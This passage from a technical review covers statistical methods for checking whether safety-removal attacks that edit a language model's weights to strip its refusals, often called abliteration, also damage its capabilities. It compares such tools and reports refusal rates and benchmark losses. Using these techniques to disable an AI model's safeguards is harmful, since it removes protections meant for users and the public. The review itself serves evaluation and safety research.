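Kübler and colleagues tested their method on compressed models, where the question is the same as after a safety-removal attack: has a change that was supposed to be harmless made the model worse? They used versions of Meta's Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights and a model from Mistral, and scored them on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. (They left out one benchmark for the 70-billion-weight model because of a fault in reading its answers.)

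The first comparisons used changes that should have no effect: rerunning the 8-billion-weight model with the same command, with different serving software, on one processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. Rounding still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers. Losses and gains nearly balanced, so total accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points, and the test did not flag any of these changes.

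Several of the compressed models did raise one. The table includes a repeat run for comparison, and a negative drop means the score rose.

| Change | Lost | Gained | Drop | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8B model, weights and activations in 8 bits | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B model, stored attention data in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
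| 8B model, weights in 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | Below 0.00001 |
| 70B model, stored attention data in 8 bits | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of flips, but losses clearly outnumber gains only in the third. The last row shows a drop of 0.3 points, which most authors would call negligible. Detecting it took 20,282 questions. At the same flip rate, even pooling the five benchmarks in the attack papers would reliably detect only drops of about 0.8 points or more.

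A tiny *p*-value can rule out luck in the choice of questions, but it doesn't show whether the model is damaged or the setup is faulty. For example, the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model lost 39 points, but the loss was much less severe when the researchers spot-checked it in other software. They concluded that the serving program had a bug.

The researchers also found they could shorten a benchmark for this purpose. They ran the 8-billion-weight model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. The shortened test is useful for detecting damage, but it no longer gives an ordinary accuracy score that could describe a model.

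### Combining several benchmarks

Testing each benchmark separately makes false alarms more likely. With five tests at a threshold of 0.05, a harmless edit has about a 23% chance of producing at least one. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to reach a single conclusion across all the benchmarks.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals. Every question counts equally, so large benchmarks influence the result most.

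The max-drop test picks out the benchmark with the strongest sign of damage. For each benchmark it computes

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and keeps the largest value. A computer then replaces every flip on every benchmark with a coin toss, thousands of times, and counts how often the largest *z* is at least as big as the real one. This allows for the fact that the evaluator went looking for the worst result.

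Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' *p*-values into a single test, so several weak signs of damage can together give clear evidence of it. The method adds up the natural logarithms of the *p*-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

Suppose an attack harms only what OpenBookQA measures. The modified model loses 40 OpenBookQA questions and gains 20, a drop of 4 points. On the other four benchmarks, about a tenth of the answers flip, with equal gains and losses. Only the max-drop test detects the damage, with *p* of about 0.03. The pooled test, which combines all 228 losses and 208 gains, gives *p* = 0.18, and Fisher's method gives 0.14.

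In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues found that the max-drop test was best when the damage fell on one benchmark, the pooled test was best when it fell equally on all of them, and Fisher's method came in between. Their real data include a possible case of damage to one skill. A version of the 8-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights lost 577 questions and gained 549 overall, which is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.21). But on a test of graduate-level science it lost 17 questions and gained only 4, and the max-drop test gave *p* = 0.014. This could still be a false alarm, since they tested 13 compressed versions in all.

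The max-drop test looks like the better main test for safety-removal attacks, because a pooled test, like an average, could easily dilute the large single-benchmark losses in the attack table. However, the evaluator has to fix the list of benchmarks beforehand, since merging OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge into one science test would change the max-drop and Fisher results, though not the pooled one.

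### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

A test can fail to find damage because there is none or because the benchmark is too small to detect it. Someone who wanted to report no significant damage could use fewer questions. Singh argues that a claim of no meaningful loss needs a different test, in which a small sample makes the claim harder to support.

A non-inferiority test does this. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest drop that would still count as negligible. The test then starts from the assumption that the true drop is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the evaluator calculates an upper limit for the drop,

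upper limit = drop + 1.645 × √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

and claims non-inferiority only if the limit is below the margin.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and a modified model loses 60 correct answers on WinoGrande and gains 55. The drop is 5/1,267, or 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.85 points. The upper limit is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.85 = 1.8 points, just inside the margin, so any loss on WinoGrande-like questions is probably smaller than 2 points.

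If the same model loses 14 RTE questions and gains 13, the drop is again 0.4 points, and it isn't significant by McNemar's test (*p* = 0.5). But the upper limit is 3.4 points, so the true loss could be well above the margin, and RTE can't show whether it is.

A drop can also be both real and negligible. Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.29-point drop with a standard error of 0.14 points, which puts its upper limit at about 0.5 points. That drop would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point.

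The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true drop is zero, is

*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √(flip rate) / margin]²

With a 10% flip rate and a 2-point margin, this comes to 1,546 questions, more than any of the five benchmarks contains. If the true drop is 1 point, only 1 point of the margin is left and the requirement rises to 6,183. Singh calculates from the flip rates in his collection that a typical compressed model needs 1,416 WinoGrande questions for a 2-point margin, more than the 1,267 available. The earlier table of detectable drops can also be read as a table of margins. For example, if a model has no true loss and the flip rate is 10%, RTE alone has an 80% chance of supporting the claim that the drop is no more than 4.7 points.

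Choosing the margin means judging how large a drop matters, which can't be determined statistically. A two-point drop is 6% of the above-chance score of a model that scores 59.4% on ARC-Challenge, but more than a third for one that scores 55.5% on WinoGrande. It therefore seems sensible to set the margin as a share of the original model's above-chance score before running the modified model.

Hardly anyone sets an equivalence margin in advance yet. Singh examined 16 claims from research papers, model developers and software documentation that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. In his larger collection, about 70% of the comparisons were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. He thinks many of the claims are probably right, but the published tests were often too small to show it.

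### Applying the tests to published tables

Wu and colleagues write that their attack causes "no significant drop in task performance", but they report no significance test. They may mean "significant" in the everyday sense of large, but the claim doesn't hold in the statistical sense.

McNemar's test requires the result for each question, and the paper gives only overall scores. A reader can still run the unpaired test, which divides the drop by the standard error for independent samples. This test overstates the noise if the two models tend to miss the same questions, so a drop that is significant under it would almost certainly be significant under McNemar's test too.

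If each benchmark was run in full, the six drops of more than 10 points are between 4.7 and 11.6 standard errors from zero. Even the least significant of them would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tries. Of the 40 comparisons, 15 show a drop with *p* below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about two. Thirteen remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and each of the eight models has at least one of these 13 drops. In three of the 13, including the only one for Hunyuan-A13B, the original score was too close to random guessing for the drop to be much evidence about ability. The other seven models each have at least one clear loss on a test they could originally do.

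The scores offer a partial check on the assumption that the full benchmarks were used. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2%, and all 16 are. RTE has 277 questions, but the table includes scores of 81.7%, 84.6% and 85.4%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 277 would give. The scoring program may have left out some unreadable answers. The discrepancy hardly affects the six large drops, which would all still be at least 2.7 standard errors from zero if each benchmark had only 200 questions.

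The unpaired test is much less useful for small drops. Qwen1.5-MoE lost 2.5 points on WinoGrande, or about 32 questions. If it got 60 questions newly wrong and 28 newly right, the paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.0005. If those counts were 250 and 218, which is possible for a model that is close to guessing, the *p*-value would be about 0.08. The published scores are the same in both cases. Releasing a file that lists which questions each model got right would take almost no effort and would let readers run the paired test.

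### Variation between runs of the attack

All the tests so far compare one original model with one modified model. They test whether this modified model is worse, which is what someone who downloads it wants to know, but not whether the attack usually causes that much damage. Many attacks involve random choices, so running the same attack again produces a different modified model, and perhaps a different drop.

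Repeating only the benchmark checks the setup, but measuring how much an attack's results vary requires repeating the attack. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for models that process images and video, reports that three repeat runs of one model had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of less than half a point on each task. The paper warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions.

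Young measured the variation between attack runs for refusals. He took ten combinations of a model and an attack method and ran each one twice, with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The refusal rate on harmful prompts changed significantly in all ten, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. From the differences *d* between the paired runs, he calculated the standard deviation of a single run as

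√(sum of *d*² / 20) = 9.2 points

The 20 is twice the number of pairs. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten pairs, and its 95% range is 6.4 to 16.1 points. In three pairs the second run also used a different batch size, which may have added to the difference. The difference between runs was still large enough to change a comparison between models. One attack left 14.2 points more refusal in a newer model than in an older one with the first seed, but no difference with the second.

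The 9.2-point figure applies to refusal rates, not to capability. Attackers choose their settings to change refusals, so refusal rates may well vary much more between runs than benchmark accuracy does. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that accuracy varies little.

Evidence from ordinary training is mixed on how much scores vary between runs. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on designing teams of AI agents, trained each version of its model three times. The standard deviations between runs were mostly below 0.6 points, with a maximum of 1.94. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a model with a new seed produced about twice as much variation as the choice of questions did. Neither paper studied safety-removal attacks, so evaluators have to measure the variation for each attack.

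Testing whether an attack lowers capability on average requires running it several times and treating each run's drop as one observation. Suppose three runs lower ARC-Challenge accuracy by 1.5, 4.0 and 6.5 points. The mean drop is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so the standard error of the mean is 2.5/√3, or 1.4 points. With only three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 10 points. The run with the 6.5-point drop may have produced a model that is clearly worse than the original, but three runs are too few to establish that the attack does damage on average.

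If most of the variation comes from the attack, adding runs would narrow that interval, but adding questions would have little effect. The attack success rate and the accuracy should also come from the same runs, as well as the same attack setting.

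## Checking for changes that leave accuracy the same

Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The modified model gets 10 of those 70 wrong but gets 10 right that the original missed. It also scores 70, so the measured drop is zero.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Original model wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
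| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

There are 20 flips, so the flip rate is 20%. The McNemar test correctly shows no sign of a net loss, because the gains balance the losses. But a flip rate this high is hard to reconcile with a claim that the attack changed only refusals.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a paper on compressed models, uses a related measure called correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. You can convert between the two measures if you know both accuracies, because the flip rate is the sum of the accuracies minus twice the agreement. Here the agreement is 60%, so the flip rate is 70 + 70 − 120 = 20%.

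Published accuracies only set limits on the flip rate. In the attack table discussed earlier, GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.7% on CoLA before and after the attack. It could have had no flips, or it could have lost 316 correct answers and gained 316 others, a flip rate of 61%. The limit is tighter for high scores. Qwen3-30B stayed at 92.3% on ARC-Challenge, so only about 90 wrong answers could have become right, and its flip rate was at most about 15%.

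### Where the measure comes from

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, cites work from 2016 on this kind of change in classifiers that developers had retrained. The term "flips" for large language models comes from Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared compressed models with their originals on seven benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. Six ways of storing the weights in fewer bits changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They also deleted weights with the 2023 pruning method whose evaluation the attack papers reused. As they deleted more weights, accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but the number of flips rose steadily.

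Their measure leaves out questions on which the model switches from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would have raised the figure by a relative 41% on ARC and 43% on MMLU.

Gains nearly match losses, even though a damaged model can lose a right answer by switching to any of three wrong options and can gain one only by switching to the single correct option. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Small disturbances mostly change answers with a narrow margin, and margins are narrower when the model is wrong, so wrong answers are more likely to change. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong.

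One 4-bit method, for example, changed 6.1% of Llama 2 13B's right answers on MMLU and 14.4% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones would lose about 30 right answers and change 72 wrong ones. By chance, a third of those 72, or 24, would become correct. The real share is usually higher because the correct option is often the model's second choice.

### An audit of 1,707 comparisons

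In his 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found a median flip rate of 12.0% but a median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. On WinoGrande the median flip rate was 9.2%, or about 117 of the 1,267 questions.

In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. The median flip rate among these was 7.2%, and only 17 had no flips. The most extreme case was a single MMLU subject with 198 questions, where the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others (17.17% each), so more than a third of the results changed while the score stayed the same. The model had 7 billion weights, and a volunteer had compressed it in about 2023. An exact tie is more likely to happen by luck on so few questions, and Singh says the case isn't typical.

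Newer compression methods flip fewer answers. The median flip rate was 13.7% in the older part of the collection and 4.8% in the newer part. But the accuracy changes shrank by a similar proportion, so the flip rate was still about five times the accuracy change.

Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on a school mathematics test. Their scores were within 0.6 points of each other, yet 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the random sample of text used during compression reversed which method scored higher. Ranking two attacks by a small difference in utility is likely to run into the same problem.

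All of this evidence comes from compression. Equal scores can also hide flips after a safety-removal attack, but the typical flip rates don't carry over. Compression disturbs the whole model slightly, in a way that resembles random noise, and Felicio found that it narrows the margin between the top two choices about as often as it widens it. A safety-removal attack targets one behaviour. It might cause far fewer flips than compression, or it might push many answers in the same direction, so losses and gains need not balance. Evaluators therefore have to count the flips for each attack.

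### Are flips a sign of damage?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for its original, so evaluations should measure how much its behavior has changed as well as how well it scores. They also tried to show that these changes do harm by giving the models MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, while two compressed versions with nearly the same benchmark accuracy scored 7.06 and 7.02. The researchers also read the answers and found that the 4-bit version ignored instructions and rambled more.

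Flips and writing quality are less closely linked than this suggests. The one compression method that caused almost no flips also lowered Llama 2 70B's grade, to 7.23. Another method changed 9.3% of Llama 2 13B's right answers on MMLU and 17.2% of its wrong ones, yet its grade rose from 6.52 to 6.86. Dutta and colleagues attribute such rises to noise in GPT-4's grading, but the same noise could affect the falls. They also call flips "only a warning" and say they may or may not lead to worse performance.

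Kübler and colleagues reject the flip rate as a test for damage. Even rerunning an unmodified model flips some answers, so there is no natural threshold above which flips mean harm. They tried a threshold of 5%, based on a remark by Dutta and colleagues, but it flagged an 8-bit version of Llama that had 8.7% flips and no loss of accuracy. It also missed a version of the 70-billion-weight model that had only 4.2% flips but had lost 0.6 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

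What matters for accuracy, they argue, is the share of flips that are losses:

drop = flip rate × (2 × share of flips that are losses − 1)

Accuracy stays the same when exactly half of the flips are from correct to incorrect, however many flips there are. That share was 49.8% for the 8-bit version with no loss, and 54.4% for the version described earlier that flipped about as many answers but lost 0.8 points.

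Kübler and colleagues are right about accuracy, but attack papers often also claim that the attack changes nothing except refusals. Balanced flips are compatible with the model being as capable as before, but they count against this stronger claim if there are clearly more of them than in a rerun. The control edit described earlier helps show how much of the change is specific to removing refusals. If reruns flip 2% of answers, a random edit flips 6% and the attack flips 7%, most of the change is unrelated to refusals.

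It also helps to check the margin between the original model's top two options on each flipped question. If it gave them 31% and 30%, the flip means little because the model was close to guessing. A flip on a question it answered with 90% confidence is much stronger evidence of a real change.

### KL divergence

Flips register only when an answer crosses the line between right and wrong. KL divergence measures how far the modified model's probabilities have moved from the original's, even if the answer stays the same. Suppose three words could come next in a sentence:

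| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Modified model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For each word, the calculation takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the modified one, and weights it by the original probability:

KL = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.085

Both models still prefer word A, so this change would not flip any answers. The preferred word can also change when the divergence is small. If the original model gives the three words probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, and the modified model gives them 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the divergence is only 0.001.

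KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which model the calculation starts from. In the first example, starting from the modified model gives 0.092 instead of 0.085, so a paper should state the starting model.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the formulas in a widely used machine-learning library. It found that when two distributions were nearly the same, rounding errors could swamp the computed KL divergence or even make it negative. For common one-variable distributions, most results were off by at least 1% at divergences near 0.001 in 16-bit arithmetic, and near one ten-millionth in 32-bit arithmetic. The usual advice is to set negative results to zero, but this only hides the error.

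### The first word and the whole answer

A language model produces a new set of probabilities for every token it writes, so an evaluator has to choose where to measure the divergence. Measuring only at the first token of the reply takes the least compute. To limit side effects, Young averaged this first-token divergence over 100 harmless prompts and kept only modified models for which it was no more than 0.1.

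Two models can begin a reply the same way and differ later on, so Young also measured divergence over whole answers. He took the original model's replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculated the probability each model gave every token in them. Suppose a reply has three tokens, to which the original gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the modified model gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The differences in log-probability are 0, 0.22 and 0, and their average is 0.07. This is not strictly a KL divergence, because it considers only the tokens the original model wrote, but it serves the same purpose. The measure ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 across the 42 modified models in Young's main comparison.

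Young then compared both measures with the average change on five capability benchmarks, using 56 modified models. First-token divergence had a rank correlation with capability change of −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24), so it did not help identify which models had lost ability. Whole-answer divergence had a correlation of −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24), and models that diverged more tended to lose more ability. The two models with the largest losses had both passed the first-token limit.

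Part of the contrast may arise because Young had already excluded models with a high first-token divergence, and a narrow range of values makes any correlation harder to find. Even so, the result shows that a low first-token divergence is poor evidence that a model is undamaged, which is what readers would want to use it for.

Whole-answer divergence can also reflect changes other than damage. The original models refused some of the harmless prompts, and nearly all the modified models refused fewer, so some of the divergence probably reflects the removal of refusals. Measuring it only on prompts that the original answered would avoid this. A model can diverge a good deal from its original without getting worse. Four modified models published by other people had whole-answer divergences between 0.085 and 0.151, higher than the best of Young's own models for the same originals, but their average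 capability changed by less than a point.

### From divergence to accuracy

Work on compression helps explain why the relationship is so loose. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. In that range, divergence still correlated with how many answers had flipped, but not with whether the flips were gains or losses.

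Very small divergences may be more reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were perturbed by controlled amounts, accuracy held steady while KL divergence was below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as divergence grew. That threshold comes from general perturbations and may not hold for an edit aimed at refusals.

Felicio studied the narrower question of how often a given divergence changes the model's most probable next token. She also calls these changes flips, but they are changes in single tokens and have no right or wrong answer. She measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, predicted the changes best. In the first example above, it is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05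 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. Doubling a disturbance roughly doubles the number of changed tokens but roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the share of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The conversion also depends on the model and the text. By Felicio's figures, a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had changed. The main reason for this range is that KL divergence is an average over tokens, and in some texts, such as worked mathematics, a few uncertain tokens account for most of it.

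KL divergence can misorder results from different models and texts, which matters when comparing papers. When Felicio compared pairs of such results, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of the pairs. For total variation, this happened in about 1% of the pairs. For the same model and text, KL divergence almost never put two copies in the wrong order, so it is a reasonable way to compare two attacks on one model.

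Neither divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that gave nearly the same divergence and the same share of changed tokens on a set of mathematics problems, but one version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. She warns that her results may not apply to fine-tuned models, which she did not test.

### Changed judgement without refusals

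Fafuła looked for changes caused by removing refusals, using a task where accuracy could barely reveal them. Two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, each with and without its refusals, predicted whether share prices would rise or fall over the coming week. Each version made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for 21,600 predictions in total. All versions read the same analysts' notes and prompt. Weekly price movements are close to random, and no version showed any skill at predicting them.

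The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove in this task. But the modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. A rising market can't explain the difference, because both versions of each model were given the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting the data.

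The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. After modification, Gemma's average fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. Gemma's fall is tiny, though larger than chance would easily produce, and Fafuła had not planned to compare the averages. The original Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, a week, in about 95% of decisions, while the modified version chose it in about 55%.

Simple checks of instruction-following would have missed most of this. All four models always produced output in the required format, and Qwen's results on the other checks were the same before and after the attack. Gemma got slightly worse at one of them. When asked for a specific price or event that would change its answer, it gave one 95% of the time before the attack and 85% after.

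The two setup errors mentioned earlier nearly led Fafuła to the wrong conclusions. A pilot study compared original and modified models that different programs had compressed. Low-confidence answers disappeared, which suggested that removing refusals also removed doubt. With uncompressed models, the share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.6 or less instead rose from 16% to 30%. The second error was an outdated chat template in the modified Gemma's download, which garbled the system prompt. Fafuła found it by checking the final prompts token by token, then threw away that model's results and collected all 5,400 decisions again.

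The corrected comparison is still limited. Both modified models came from the same supplier, whose procedure is not fully public, and the study covers a single task in Polish. It also has no control edit, so we can't tell whether the extra optimism comes from removing refusals or would follow from any weight change of similar size.

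## Testing what the five benchmarks leave out

Attack papers treat a small average drop on a few short tests as evidence that general capability is intact, but those tests cover only some of a model's abilities. A steady ARC-Challenge score is good evidence that a model can still answer school science questions. It is evidence that the model can still write code only if the two abilities tend to fall together.

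In the five usual tasks, the model reads a short passage at most and gives one answer from a fixed list. It never has to:

- write a long, coherent text
- solve a mathematics problem in several steps
- write a working program
- follow detailed instructions about form or length
- find and combine information in a long document
- use a tool, such as a search engine
- complete a task that takes many steps

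Small damage can add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ. Suppose an attack lowers *p* from 95% to 93%. Accuracy on one-step questions would fall by 2 points, which the suite could easily miss, but success on ten-step tasks would fall from 60% to 48%. Real models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

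### A large loss in arithmetic

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested tools that remove refusals by editing a model's weights, a technique often called abliteration. He had scores before and after editing for three tools on three models of seven to nine billion weights. Two of his benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, are multiple-choice. The third, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and the model has to write out a solution.

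Tool A tries many settings automatically, while tools B and C edit the model in one pass. The figures in the table are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Tool | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | A | −1.56 | −1.54 | **−18.81** |
| DeepSeek-7B | A | −0.49 | −0.22 | −4.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B | B | −0.39 | +0.15 | −0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | B | −0.76 | −0.16 | −0.91 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | C | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
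| DeepSeek-7B | C | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | C | −0.32 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | A | −0.28 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | B | −0.69 | −0.75 | +1.51 |

Yi's multiple-choice scores showed some sign of the damage but understated it. Its drops of about 1.5 points on MMLU and HellaSwag were the largest of the nine on both tests, and each was more than 2.5 standard errors from zero, even by the unpaired test. But Yi lost less than 4% of its above-chance performance on each of these tests, compared with 27% of its GSM8K score. Most attack papers would call a 1.5-point drop negligible. At a 10% flip rate, no single one of the five usual benchmarks could reliably detect a drop that small, although all five together could.

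DeepSeek-7B had the second-largest loss on GSM8K, 4.5 points, but its MMLU score fell by only 0.5, too little to be a useful warning. Three other edits lowered MMLU by more than that, and GSM8K rose after one of them. The 4.5-point loss is a little over two standard errors, so some of it may be chance.

Young suggests that arithmetic may share parts of the network with refusal. If so, other ways of removing Yi's refusals should also have hurt its arithmetic, but tools B and C changed its GSM8K score by only +1.5 and −0.4 points. This evidence is not decisive, because his main results give refusal rates only for tool A, and the other two may have removed fewer refusals.

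Compounding errors probably explain part of the loss. If a typical problem took five steps, Yi's scores would correspond to getting 93% of steps right before the edit and 88% after it. That drop of about five points is still larger than the 1.5-point drop on MMLU, so either the edit damaged arithmetic more than knowledge or something else lowered the score. Formatting could have lowered it, since the scoring program accepted answers only in a strict format. Young also ran each tool only once per model, so another run of tool A might have harmed Yi less.

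He tested a fourth model, Zephyr-7B, only after editing, so there is no original score to show whether editing damaged it. The versions from tools A and B scored 33.4% and 33.2% on GSM8K. He takes this as a sign that the model's abilities were stable, but two equally damaged models would also have similar scores.

### Losses concentrated in programming

In 2026, Young ran a broader comparison on newer and mostly larger models. He started from ten originals with 4 to 32 billion weights, in the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, and edited each with four or five methods to get 42 modified models. He tested them on five benchmarks that all require a written answer:

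- **MMLU-Pro:** difficult questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. The model reasons in writing before it chooses.
- **GSM8K:** the same arithmetic problems as before, but with a more flexible scoring rule.
- **IFEval:** requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. An answer counts only if it meets every condition.
- **HumanEval and MBPP:** short programming tasks. The evaluator runs each program to see whether it works.

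The table gives the average change over all 42 models and the most extreme results, in points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average change | Largest drop | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

These results partly support the attack papers. The average over the five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and for 32 of the 42 models it changed by less than a point. However, some of the edits were weak. The modified models still refused 31.5% of a set of harmful prompts on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals, and one edit did not reduce refusals at all. An edit that leaves many refusals in place may reduce capability less than one that removes them all.

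Only four of the 210 individual scores fell by 5 points or more, and all four were on programming tests. The next table shows them and the worst result from a variant that Young tested separately.

| Modified model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, edit 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | **−13.2** |
| OLMo-2-32B, edit 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −1.2 | **−5.6** |
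| Gemma-4-31B, edit 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | **−6.7** | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, edit 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −3.7 | **−8.4** |
| Gemma-4-31B, corrected variant | **−9.7** | About −0.3 | **−10.4** | **−53.0** | **−33.6** |

In the first four rows, neither MMLU-Pro nor GSM8K moved by more than 0.4 points. With 210 comparisons, chance alone will produce some large drops, but it is unlikely to explain the first row. By the unpaired test, that row's 13.2-point loss is more than four standard errors from zero and remains significant after a correction for all 210 comparisons. The losses in the other three rows are not significant after the correction, though a paired test might confirm them.

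For the corrected variant, Young adjusted one method to suit the internal design of four of the models. It removed more refusals than the uncorrected method on all four, but it seriously damaged two. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average, including 19.2 on MBPP and 13.4 on HumanEval. Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average, and its HumanEval score fell from 92.7% to about 40%. Young notes that the edit to these two models was also stronger, so the correction itself may not be the cause.

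The GSM8K result for Gemma-4-31B is the most surprising. GSM8K revealed the damage to Yi in 2025, but Gemma's score on it barely changed even though its HumanEval score fell by more than half. An evaluator who had read the earlier study and added only an arithmetic test would have missed the problem. The MMLU-Pro score fell clearly, by 9.7 points, but this was less than a fifth of the drop on HumanEval.

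Some of the measured loss in programming could come from the testing software misreading answers, as with multiple-choice tests. Young found that his testing program was deleting the first word of every MBPP answer, which reduced the score to zero until he fixed it. An edit that changes how a model lays out its code could cause a milder version of this problem. Reading a sample of the failed programs would show whether the logic is wrong or only the layout.

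### When one benchmark can stand in for others

The best evidence that a small suite can be enough comes from Hossain and colleagues. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and attack they tested, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more. Scores on IFEval, the conversation test MT-Bench, and harder tests of mathematics and programming each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. They cite this agreement as a reason to use MMLU-Pro alone in their main experiments.

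Scores on MBPP and a test of hazardous knowledge tended to fall when MMLU-Pro scores did, but by less. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no relationship with MMLU-Pro scores. Hossain and colleagues conclude that any of the four closely related tests can reasonably stand in for the others, but that using a combination is safer.

Their result and Young's are compatible if damage has two parts. One part is shared, and lowers every benchmark by the same amount. The other part is specific to each benchmark and includes random noise. Let *g* be the standard deviation of the shared part from one attacked model to the next, and *s* the standard deviation of the specific part. If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation between the drops on any two benchmarks is

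correlation = *g*² / (*g*² + *s*²)

When *s* is 3 points and the shared damage varies a great deal (*g* = 10), the correlation is 0.92 and one benchmark predicts another very well. The correlation drops to 0.10 when the shared damage varies little (*g* = 1), and one benchmark is then almost useless for predicting the others.

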